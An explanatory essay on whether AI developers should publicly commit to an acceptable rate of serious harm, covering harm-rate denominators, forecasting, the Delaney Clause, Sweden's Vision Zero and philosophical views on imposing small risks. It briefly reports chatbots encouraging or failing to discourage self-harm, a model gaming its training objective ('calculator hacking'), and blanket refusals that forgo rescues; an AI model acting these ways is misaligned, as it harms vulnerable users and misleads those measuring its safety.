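# Should AI Developers Publicly Commit to an Acceptable Rate of Serious Harm?

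## What an acceptable rate of harm is

An acceptable rate of harm is the frequency of deaths and grave injuries that those responsible for an activity will accept in exchange for its benefits. Some industries have worked with such rates for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that in American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The companies that develop general-purpose AI systems rarely publish such rates. It is hard to argue about whether they should without first settling what the rate would count and what publishing it would commit a company to.

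The question of an acceptable rate of harm arises because so many people use AI models that even a tiny failure rate produces failures. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, every week (Rocha, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, 2026). More than 300 million people a week ask it about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as Q × p, the number of queries times the probability that any one of them goes wrong. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If people send a model a million queries a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful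 answer, the model gives one harmful answer a day on average. A bit over a third of days would have none, and some would have two or three. At a billion queries a day, the same model would give an average of a thousand harmful answers a day.

Most harmful answers hurt nobody, but some fraction of them will. A developer can lower p, but unless p reaches zero, a very large Q will still result in some harmful answers. A company that keeps such a system running therefore accepts some number of deaths in practice, even if it never states that number.

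### Serious harm, and an invented chatbot

Serious harm here means death, or injury that is life-threatening or permanently disabling. The definition deliberately leaves out distress, financial loss and bad advice that nobody acts on, which all matter but would far outnumber the deaths in any count. Legal definitions differ. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) criticize the European Union's AI Act for defining "serious incident" in a way that excludes many harms common sense would include. California's law on frontier AI is narrower still. It covers catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, so it would ordinarily exclude one user's death after bad medical advice.

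The harm rate is the number of serious harms a system causes, divided by some unit of use. It is hard to tell which harms the system caused, because people who ask a chatbot about chest pain or suicide are already at higher risk than people who ask for recipes, and some of them would have died whatever it answered.

A hypothetical health chatbot has 20 million users a year, who each have 50 health conversations with it, or 1 billion in total. It causes one death per 100 million conversations, which is 10 deaths a year, or one for every 2 million users. It also prevents 40 deaths a year, say by persuading people with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance when they would otherwise have gone to bed. A real developer would know how many users and conversations its chatbot had, but would struggle to learn how many deaths it caused or prevented.

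On these numbers, 30 more people are alive at the end of each year than if the chatbot did not exist. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis must subtract the harm a system prevents from the harm it causes. Risk managers use the term marginal risk for the risk a system adds compared with some baseline. This chatbot's marginal risk is negative compared with having no chatbot, but positive compared with a rival product that prevents the same 40 deaths and causes only 5. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers choose their baselines inconsistently. Some compare a system with human performance, others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. A harm rate avoids this problem by counting only the 10 deaths the chatbot causes. But the 10 who die and the 40 who live are mostly different people, and choosing a baseline does not settle whether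 saving the 40 justifies the deaths of the 10.

### The choice of denominator

The health chatbot's record of 10 deaths a year across all users can also be stated as one death per 100 million conversations, or one death per 2 million users per year. The harm sounds negligible when stated per conversation, but the yearly total could be front-page news.

Each unit suits a different purpose. Miles make sense for cars because a driver's exposure grows with distance. The rate per conversation, which looks like the nearest equivalent for a chatbot, can fall without anyone being safer. If users doubled their conversations to 100 a year and the deaths stayed at ten, the rate would halve. The rate per user-year is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the chatbot, but it is an average across users whose risks may differ greatly. If all ten deaths occurred among 200,000 users with a severe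 mental illness, their risk would be 1 in 20,000 a year, a hundred times the published figure, and everyone else's would be zero.

Real disclosures show the same effect. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) described health use of ChatGPT in three ways: more than 5% of all messages, one in four weekly users, and more than 40 million people a day. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The second definition is broader but gives a smaller percentage because its denominator is messages instead of people. The company also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 of the 800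 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco, said in HT World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* that a percentage that sounds small can be quite a few people at that scale.

The denominator can be wrong. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI acknowledges in a study that one person with several accounts or devices may count more than once. Any double counting makes the harm rate per person look lower than it is.

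Having no denominator is worse. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which lists 149 documented AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Those figures don't show whether AI became more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. They propose defining the question before counting, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the event to count and T the period.

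The researchers tried this on American users who seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Between 2024 and 2025, conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of bad responses per conversation therefore fell by almost half while their total rose. The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot, and the researchers' own error model gives only 59% weight to the conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell. Whatever the exact figures, a developer that commits to an acceptable rate of harm per conversation can meet it every year while the number of people harmed keeps rising.

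### Bad answers and dead people

Very few of those 4 million conversations are known to have ended in an injury. Mengesha and colleagues searched an incident database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. After removing duplicates and general commentary, they found three individual cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm for 2025, in which they counted four harms. News-based databases like this one miss most harms, so four is a minimum, and nobody knows how many of the 4 million conversations contributed to a death.

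Developers mostly measure harmful outputs, meaning what the system writes, but a serious harm is an outcome, something that happens to a person. OpenAI, for example, reported a 65% fall in responses on suicide and self-harm that did not fully comply with its standards. That figure measures outputs. Deaths could have fallen by more or less than 65%, depending on whether the worst responses were among those that disappeared.

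The rate of bad outputs also depends heavily on how a bad output is defined. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested several chatbots with simulated crises and counted red flags in their replies. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 raised at least one flag in 46.7% of trials and five or more in 10%. Either number could be reported as its "harm rate". *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* computes expected incidents under three definitions, each broader than the last: harmful answers only, then also any failure to refuse, then also gibberish. Testers also choose difficult prompts. OpenAI warns that error rates on its hardest evaluations do not represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying such a rate by a billion conversations would not give the number of bad answers, let alone the number of deaths.

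Output rates have an advantage because bad answers are common enough to count within weeks, while deaths are rare and slow to come to light. A developer could sensibly track both, provided it did not present the rate of bad answers as the rate of deaths.

### Five numbers that are easy to confuse

A company that publishes a figure for deaths might mean any of five things by it. The table gives an example of each for the health chatbot. All the figures except the measured rate are illustrative.

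| Term | Meaning | Deaths per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | What happened over a past period | 10 last year |
| Forecast | What the developer expects to happen | 8 next year |
| Target | What the developer is trying to reach, whether or not missing it has consequences | 5 |
| Limit | The rate above which the activity must stop or change | 20 |
| Stated tolerance | A published, nonzero rate that the developer says it regards as acceptable | 10 |

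A developer can forecast 8 deaths without approving of them, and the actual number may be very different. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same measurement to live traffic. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of what happened. But for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the model's training objective, they had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. If a forecast of 8 deaths were too low by the same factor, about 170 people would die.

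The health chatbot's developer also couldn't check its death rate by reading a sample of conversations. Williams and colleagues put the lowest frequency at which they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or one case in 33,000. The chatbot's deaths are three thousand times rarer than that. Tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models handle billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore extrapolates from the test queries most likely to produce a failure. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding what to fix before release, but they are much too imprecise to show that a company has kept a promise to stay below 10 deaths.

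Targets and limits differ in what happens when the developer fails to meet them. Ziosi and colleagues remark that some safety objectives are legally binding and others aspirational, and readers often can't tell which from the wording alone. A regulator can also impose a limit over the developer's objections, whereas a tolerance is the developer's own judgement about its residual risk, the risk that remains once its chosen safeguards are in place. The two can differ. In the table, the limit is double the tolerance, which leaves room for harm to exceed the tolerance by chance in some years.

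### Harms that happen once

Every rate discussed so far has been for a harm that happens repeatedly. A single catastrophe, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with an AI system's help, instead has a probability, which people estimate from models and expert judgement.

The two can look alike when expressed as expected deaths. A one-in-100,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people has an expected toll of 10 deaths a year, the same as the health chatbot's. But after a year, the chatbot's developer has about ten deaths to examine and can correct a wrong estimate fairly soon. The catastrophe will almost certainly not have happened, and that would be true even if its yearly probability were one in 1,000, so we would learn almost nothing about whether the estimate was wrong until the catastrophe happened.

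For some catastrophes, nobody can yet defend a number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tried to replace companies' differing thresholds for misuse with limits on expected harm, but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a quantitative limit. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards, as a stand-in for a level of risk. A risk threshold states the limit directly as a probability and severity of harm. The case for publishing an acceptable rate is strongest for repeated harms, because somebody could eventually show that the rate was wrong.

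### When a number becomes a commitment

To make a public commitment, a developer has to publish a specific number rather than hold a tolerance privately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises existing AI thresholds for using phrases such as "meaningful uplift", for the help a model might give to a maker of biological weapons, which identify a real concern but are too vague for anyone to enforce consistently. For the health chatbot, the template from Mengesha and colleagues would require a more precise measure, the number of health conversations with adult users each calendar year that lead to a death caused by the chatbot's advice.

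The developer must also state its acceptable rate in advance, because a company that chooses the rate after counting the year's deaths can always choose one it has met. Williams and colleagues guarded against a similar temptation by freezing their predictions before they looked at the results, though they had revised their method after the model's release.

Finally, the developer has to commit to a consequence for exceeding the rate. Otherwise it has only published an opinion about how much harm is acceptable. The health chatbot's maker, for example, might announce in December that it accepts no more than one death per 100 million conversations in the coming year, and that above this rate it will withdraw advice on medicines until outside doctors have reviewed the cases.

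## Zero harm as a claim and as an aim

When a company announces that it will accept one death per 100 million conversations, an obvious reply is that the only acceptable number is zero. People who say this can mean different things. Some are making a factual claim that a properly made product harms nobody. Others are setting a condition that any product that harms somebody must come off the market. Others are stating an aim, that developers should keep trying to reduce deaths however few there are. The health chatbot causes 10 deaths a year and prevents 40. The factual claim is false for this chatbot, and the condition would require shutting it down. The aim would allow it to keep running while its developer worked to reduce the 10 deaths.

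### Zero as a statement of fact

A developer could make the factual claim in good faith and still be badly wrong. Suppose doctors review a random million of the health chatbot's billion conversations and find no deaths. By a standard statistical rule, if n trials produce no events, a true rate of up to about 3/n is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence. Here that is about 3 deaths per million conversations, or 3,000 a year. The doctors couldn't tell from their review whether the number of deaths a year was zero, the actual 10, or 3,000.

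Whether something counts as zero can also depend on how sensitive the test is. American food law lets farmers give livestock certain drugs that cause cancer if approved tests find no residue in the meat. The US Department of Justice (1995) advised that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not declare meat free of residue once a test had found some, even if the amount was below the agency's own level of "no significant risk". Meat with the same amount of residue could therefore pass one year and fail the next if a more sensitive test was introduced.

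### The Delaney Clause

That rule about meat is an exception to the Delaney Clause, which Congress enacted for food additives in 1958 and for colourings in 1960. Under the clause, the FDA may not approve any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, no matter how small the risk or how useful the additive.

Congress had a respectable reason for being so strict. According to *Public Citizen v. Young* (D.C. Cir. 1987), a federal appeals court ruling on the clause, Health Secretary Arthur Flemming told legislators that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. He promised to ask for more discretion if scientists ever found out. A ban spared regulators from defending a number they did not have. The same reasoning has some force today for engineered pandemics, where nobody can yet defend a numerical limit.

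The ban became harder to apply as science improved. Merrill (1988), a former FDA chief counsel, describes several pressures on the agency in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*. Chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces of substances in food. Some came from packaging materials that people once thought could not migrate into food, as Merrill had noted in an earlier article. Each newly detected trace was potentially a food additive and so subject to the clause. Toxicologists meanwhile tested more chemicals with more sensitive methods and found that some popular ones were carcinogens. People had used saccharin since the early 1900s, and diabetics valued it, but animal tests did not link it to cancer until the early 1970s. Researchers also found that ordinary food is full of natural substances that cause cancer in laboratory animals, which made a ban on traces of artificial ones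 look arbitrary.

In 1986 the FDA tried to make an exception by approving two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. Its scientific reviewers put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the first and one in nine million for the second. The agency called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and said it would generally exempt anything below one in a million. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled, "with some reluctance", that Congress had allowed no such exception.

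A risk that is trivial for one person may still kill somebody in a large population. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had used Red No. 19 throughout their lives, it would have caused about 27 cancers by the worst-case estimate. Orange No. 17, which the clause also banned, would have caused about a hundredth of one cancer.

The clause could even make people less safe. The court imagined a manufacturer that has to give up a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of one in 20 million. The manufacturer might switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million, which would be legal because the law demanded zero risk only for cancer. The clause still has effects like this. The FDA (2025) revoked its authorisation of Red No. 3, a cherry-red food dye, because high doses cause cancer in male rats. The agency also said that the mechanism does not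 occur in humans, and that the evidence does not support claims that the dye puts people at risk.

### Sweden's Vision Zero

Sweden's parliament adopted zero harm as an aim in October 1997. The long-run goal of Vision Zero, the country's road safety policy, is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The roads stayed open, but the policy placed more responsibility on the people who design roads and vehicles. They were to assume that drivers make mistakes and build a system in which those mistakes don't kill. Roundabouts, for example, tend to produce more crashes than traffic lights, but the crashes are slower and fewer people die.

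*Vision zero*, a history of the policy, describes its principle as one that bars professional providers from trading citizens' life and health for other benefits to society. Taken literally, this would have required closing the roads in 1997. Defenders of Vision Zero instead treat each compromise between safety and mobility as temporary, something to undo as soon as a better design exists.

Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, ask whether it is rational to pursue a goal that nobody expects to reach, because the most common criticism of the policy was that it was irrational. They argue that a goal has to be approachable, but not necessarily achievable. Political movements pursue freedom and justice without expecting to achieve them fully, and it would be odd to tell them to choose an easier goal.

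Approachability is one of four tests that Rosencrantz (2006), in *Rational policy goals*, applies to Vision Zero. Because a goal exists to guide action, it must also be precise, motivating and "evaluable", meaning that people can measure progress towards it. Vision Zero passes all four tests, though some only narrowly. It has no deadline, so it is never too late to achieve it, and a government that misses an interim target can replace it with an easier one. It also gives no way to weigh deaths against serious injuries, which was a problem because deaths had fallen since 1997 and serious injuries had not. A goal that is too distant may also discourage people, and Rosencrantz leaves open whether Vision Zero does. Belin is more optimistic, suggesting in a thesis on the policy that unrealistic targets may "inspire stakeholders to do more than they would otherwise have done".

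Sweden also set interim targets above zero. The first was to halve annual deaths from 540 to 270 by 2007. In 2005 there were still 440, and the country missed the target. *Management by objectives*, from the Swedish transport administration Trafikverket, describes an evaluation that attributed the failure mainly to a shortage of effective measures. It also found that the people who set the target had neither consulted the parties who would have to meet it nor obtained commitments from them. In the terms used for the health chatbot, 270 was a target and not a stated tolerance. It shows that a government can publish a nonzero number while refusing to call any death acceptable.

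An AI developer could copy this arrangement, but it would have trouble with one of the four tests. The health chatbot's maker can approach zero deaths, since it can get from 10 to 9. But Sweden can count its road deaths every year, while the developer would struggle to count the deaths its chatbot causes. Rosencrantz gives the example of a goal to cut pollution to a level too low to measure, which fails for the same reason. Zero deaths would be that sort of goal for a developer with no way to find out how its users fare.

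### What people will pay to reach zero

Zero harm appeals to people partly because they value the last step towards it far more than its effect on safety would suggest. In *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) surveyed more than 1,500 people at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each person examined an invented product, either a $10 insecticide or a $2 toilet cleaner. The interviewer said that the current version caused 15 injuries of each of two types, such as skin poisoning and inhalation poisoning, for every 10,000 bottles. Participants then said how much more they would pay for versions that cut each type of injury to 10, 5 or zero per 10,000 bottles.

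Each cut of five prevents the same number of injuries. Economic theory predicts that people will pay slightly less for each successive cut, partly because they have less money left after paying for the previous one. The table shows the average extra payment per bottle for each cut.

| Product and buyers | From 15 to 10 | From 10 to 5 | From 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | $1.04 | $0.34 | $2.41 |
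| Insecticide, young children | $1.84 | $0.54 | $5.71 |
| Toilet cleaner, no young children | $0.65 | $0.19 | $0.83 |
| Toilet cleaner, young children | $0.99 | $0.24 | $0.99 |

The second step fits the theory, but the third does not. Parents buying insecticide would pay about $11,400 per pair of injuries prevented to remove the last five injuries of each type, compared with about $1,100 to remove the five before. Depending on the product and the injuries, between 59% and 75% of people valued the last step above the middle one, and at most 11% did the opposite, so the averages do not come from just a few unusual people.

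Viscusi and colleagues offer three possible reasons why people place extra value on reducing a risk to zero. Once a risk is gone, people no longer have to worry or think about it. They may also overestimate small risks, and so overestimate the benefit of removing them. And according to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, people give small probabilities too much weight but give zero no weight. Peace of mind is a real benefit, and a buyer may reasonably pay for it. The other two explanations are poor reasons for a developer to spend its safety budget on preventing the last few injuries if the same money would prevent more injuries elsewhere.

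The survey's interviewers also described a version with one *more* injury of each type per 10,000 bottles, and between 62% and 77% of people refused to buy it at any discount. Users who had assumed that a chatbot was harmless might likewise see a published death rate as a new risk, even if the chatbot had not changed. The purchases were hypothetical, though, and the injuries were not deaths. The researchers designed the study to test how people reason, and they warn against treating the dollar amounts as estimates for the whole population.

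### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI has described harm both as something it will not tolerate and as something it must balance against usefulness. In January 2026 Elon Musk warned people not to use ChatGPT and shared an article that connected it with nine deaths. TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* (2026) records Sam Altman's reply. Altman wrote that almost a billion people used ChatGPT and "some of them may be in very fragile mental states". He said the company had to protect them "while also making sure our guardrails still allow all of our users to benefit". He also complained that Musk sometimes called ChatGPT too restrictive and sometimes too relaxed. Altman openly acknowledged a trade-off but did not say what rate of harm would be acceptable.

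OpenAI's later post on violence, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), is sterner. It calls mass shootings and other attacks "an unacceptable and grave reality", and announces a "zero-tolerance policy for using our tools to assist in committing violence". The first phrase describes violence in the world, and the second is a rule for users, which the company enforces by banning people who break it. Neither is a claim that ChatGPT never contributes to violence, or a promise that it never will. A company can have a zero-tolerance rule and still expect some violations.

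Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI describes trying to reduce harm while weighing safety against other goals. It describes its principles for its models as "maximizing helpfulness and user freedom while minimizing the risk of harm", and says that it will prioritise safety while "balancing privacy and other civil liberties". When users are in distress, its "goal is to avoid facilitating harmful acts". OpenAI does not claim in any of these passages that no harm occurs. It comes closest to implying this where it calls violence unacceptable without naming a failure rate that it would accept, so readers may suppose that the rate is zero. Companies have a motive not to name a rate, because American juries have punished carmakers that put such trade-offs in writing (Viscusi, 2015, *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*).

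### Ten deaths and forty rescues

The health chatbot's developer can reliably stop causing deaths through health advice only by no longer giving it. Refusing every health question would prevent 10 deaths a year but lose the 40 lives the chatbot saves, so 30 more people would die each year.

More selective refusals could do better. Suppose the developer can choose among the policies below, where every figure between the two extremes is invented.

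| Policy | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as now | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Refuse the most dangerous questions | 5 | 38 | 33 |
| Refuse anything doubtful | 2 | 32 | 30 |
| Refuse all health questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first set of refusals prevents five deaths but forgoes two rescues. The next prevents three more deaths and forgoes six rescues. Preventing the last two deaths means forgoing 32 rescues, or 16 per death, yet the shoppers in Greensboro would probably have valued this step most. A developer that cared only about the total number of lives would stop after the first set and accept the other five deaths, much as software engineers set reliability targets below 100%. A refusal policy saves lives on balance only if it prevents more deaths than it loses rescues. For this chatbot, a policy that prevents half the deaths must lose fewer than one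 in eight of the rescues.

The harm from a refusal would depend on what people did next. Some would ask a doctor, and others would ask a rival chatbot, whose answers might save some of the 40 and kill some of the 10. Similarly, a manufacturer that can no longer use one dye may switch to a worse one.

The harm rate would reflect none of this, because it includes only deaths the chatbot causes. It would ordinarily exclude someone with stroke symptoms who gets a refusal, goes to bed and dies. A developer that published only its harm rate could refuse every health question and report a rate of zero.

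## Whether it is permissible to impose a small risk of death on many people

Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to kill one person to make life more convenient for others. Yet governments build roads and offer vaccines knowing that some people will die as a result. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, imagines a flu vaccine that kills about one in a million people who receive it. If 10 million people are vaccinated, about ten will die. A health service that killed ten chosen people to protect the rest from flu would be committing murder, but most people think it is fine to offer the vaccine.

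The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose work Fried criticises, gives two examples that show the same tension. In the first, Jones is trapped in severe pain under live television cables, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 20 minutes. Scanlon thinks we must free him at once, even if hundreds of millions of people are watching. But he also thinks we may build new transmission towers to improve reception, although some of the builders will probably be hurt as badly as Jones.

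The health chatbot is more like the vaccine and the towers. It causes 10 deaths a year and prevents 40, and nobody chooses which 10 people die. Philosophers have several explanations of what makes such risks permissible, and these explanations lead to different conclusions about which chatbots a developer may run.

### Maximising expected benefit

Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce. When outcomes are uncertain, they usually multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total. This method assumes that a death counts the same whoever dies, and that benefits to some people can make up for harm to others. By this method, the health chatbot is clearly permissible because it saves more people than it kills.

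*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) gives the main argument for this method, which is that it works reliably when there are many similar cases. If experts correctly expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, making belts compulsory will save about 100 people a year, because chance evens out over so many accidents. The argument does not work for a single rare event, where chance cannot even out.

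Hansson objects that the method ignores how risk is distributed. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only available repairman can fix it, but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths, compared with 10 for releasing the gas, so a utilitarian would send him. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

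With ten lives at stake, many people would side with the utilitarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a closer case, a choice between a 90% risk of death for one person and a 1% risk for each of 100 people. The expected tolls are 0.9 and 1 deaths, and it seems reasonable to accept the extra 0.1 to avoid putting one person at such high risk. A utilitarian who counts only deaths would have to choose the 90% risk, because its expected toll is lower.

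### A right not to be put at risk

A right not to be put at risk would protect the repairman. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, explains why people believe in such a right. Suppose somebody plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man, the gun does not fire, and the man never finds out. He is unharmed, but he has surely been wronged. He would have been entitled to use force to prevent it, and the state would be entitled to punish the person who did it.

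Almost everything we do puts somebody at risk. Making toast slightly raises the chance that a neighbour will die in a fire. If people have a right against every such risk, nobody is allowed to make toast, drive or run a chatbot. Holm calls this the "Paralysis Problem" in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*.

The obvious solution is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that his own rights-based tradition could justify such a threshold. Stealing a pin violates the owner's rights even though the loss is tiny, so it is hard to see why a tiny probability of harm should be exempt.

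Smith's examples show that a threshold also gives strange results. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and somebody puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random and fires it at a sleeping man for fun. The risk is below the threshold, but the act would still be outrageous. Smith also describes a choice, adapted from the philosopher David McCarthy, between two ways to dump a toxic chemical. Putting it in a pond gives one neighbour a one in 1,000 chance of harm. Putting it in a river gives each of a million people downstream a one in a million chance. The threshold forbids the pond and allows the river, although the river carries a chance of more than 60% that somebody will be harmed. A company with millions of users is in a similar position to the person at the river. The health chatbot gives each user a one in 2 million chance of death, well below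 the threshold, so the right would not restrict the developer even if the chatbot saved nobody.

McCarthy prefers the view that every risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can make the infringement permissible. For example, someone who will die without a drug may take it from a neighbour's supply without asking, even though the neighbour has a right to it. Thomson (1990) supports part of this view in *The Realm of Rights*. She describes a man who comes home and turns on the light, which badly burns his neighbour through freakish coincidences. Thomson argues that the man has infringed his neighbour's claim not to be harmed, although he is not at fault. By the same reasoning, the health chatbot's developer could take every sensible precaution and still infringe the claims of the 10 people who die. Holm describes a version of this approach in which anyone who infringes a right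 owes compensation.

Smith objects that this makes rights too weak, because even wanting toast would be a good enough reason to infringe a neighbour's right. The objection has much less force against the health chatbot, whose developer can point to 40 lives saved, than it would against a chatbot that caused 10 deaths a year and only entertained people.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Scanlon's contractualism holds that an action is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so a million people's headaches cannot add up to outweigh one person's death. But when an action is risky, contractualists have to decide whether to consider people's objections ex ante, when everyone faces a small chance of dying, or ex post, when a few people have died and the rest are fine.

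Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out his main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
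- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names the doctors already know.

Suppose death is 0 and full health is 10 on a scale where life with a paralysed leg is 8. For a child named Ann, vaccine 1 has an expected value of 8 and vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true for every other child. If the doctors use vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, but the doctors can tell each family that they chose what was best for that child on the evidence they had. They could not say this to the 1,000 families whose children vaccine 3 was certain not to protect. Frick therefore ranks vaccine 2 first, vaccine 1 second and vaccine 3 last.

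An ex post contractualist gives full weight to the complaint of whoever dies. Vaccine 2 is almost certain to kill somebody, and death is worse than a paralysed leg, so on this view the doctors should use vaccine 1. The view is appealing because a child who dies has lost everything, however good her chances were. Its drawback is that a million children lose the use of a leg to save about 1,000 lives. Scanlon originally took the ex post view, but Rüger notes that Scanlon has since changed his position and credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

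Fried thinks contractualists face a dilemma. If they judge risks ex ante, and everyone has roughly the same chances of harm and benefit, each person will prefer whichever rule does best on average. Contractualists then reach the same answer as the utilitarians they set out to oppose. If they judge risks ex post, anyone who knew that an activity would kill them would veto it. Nearly every activity kills somebody eventually, so the result is what the economist and philosopher John Broome called "moral gridlock", with no skyscrapers, cars or planes.

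Scanlon avoided gridlock by allowing risky activities if people take reasonable precautions. Fried replies that somebody still has to decide which precautions are reasonable. She imagines a city building a stadium. With $1 million of safety measures, the construction will kill four passers-by on average. With $10 million it will kill two, and with $50 billion it will kill one. Hardly anyone would insist on spending the $50 billion, but the only way to explain where to stop is to weigh money against lives. Economists do this openly by putting a price on small reductions in risk.

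Fried's criticism is convincing where risks are spread evenly. Where they are uneven, she accepts that ex ante contractualism does differ from utilitarianism, because people who face more danger have a stronger complaint. She thinks such cases are rare for bodily harm, partly because we seldom know how people's risks differ. But a chatbot's developer may know a good deal about how its users' risks differ, because users tell the chatbot their ages, illnesses and worries.

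In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live with. This would keep contractualists from ignoring either, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

### Known and unknown victims

If what is permissible depends on people's prospects, it can matter a great deal whether anyone knows who will die. Fried discusses two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm, who thinks a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But she thinks the town may not stop a driver from braking for a pedestrian who is already in the road, even if braking would kill five patients in the ambulance. Everyone had reason to accept the speeding policy in advance, but the pedestrian in the road no longer has reason to accept it.

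Fried replies that the town could foresee the pedestrian's death in both cases, and that the main difference is how vividly people can picture it. We find it horrifying to let a particular person die in front of us. She thinks a workable policy has to allow for that feeling, but she doubts that the feeling shows a deeper moral difference.

Rüger gives a stranger example, in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 made of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will be permanently disfigured by broken glass. If you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will tell you to save her, because her death would be much worse for her than disfigurement would be for any one of the others. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody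 knows who is in which. If disfigurement reduces a person's well-being from 10 to 9.5, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then implies that you should let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should make it right to let someone be killed, and it does seem a poor reason.

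Frick does argue for giving priority to people we can identify. In another of his examples, a miner called Jones is trapped underground, and the money needed to rescue him could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because someone facing certain death has a much stronger claim than someone whose risk would fall by two percentage points. But with 1,000 other miners, the money would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that his theory goes too far in still favoring Jones and must be supplemented by some other principle. Zameska defends a similar priority from an ex post view in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, arguing that we owe justifications to actual people, and that a statistical victim may turn out not to exist.

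The health chatbot's developer could face the same choice. Its staff might be able to either help one user who seems to be in immediate danger or spend the same time on a correction that would prevent two deaths next year. Helping the user is defensible, but it would be very hard to justify if the correction would prevent 20 deaths. A harm rate can't guide this choice, because it counts that user's death the same as any other.

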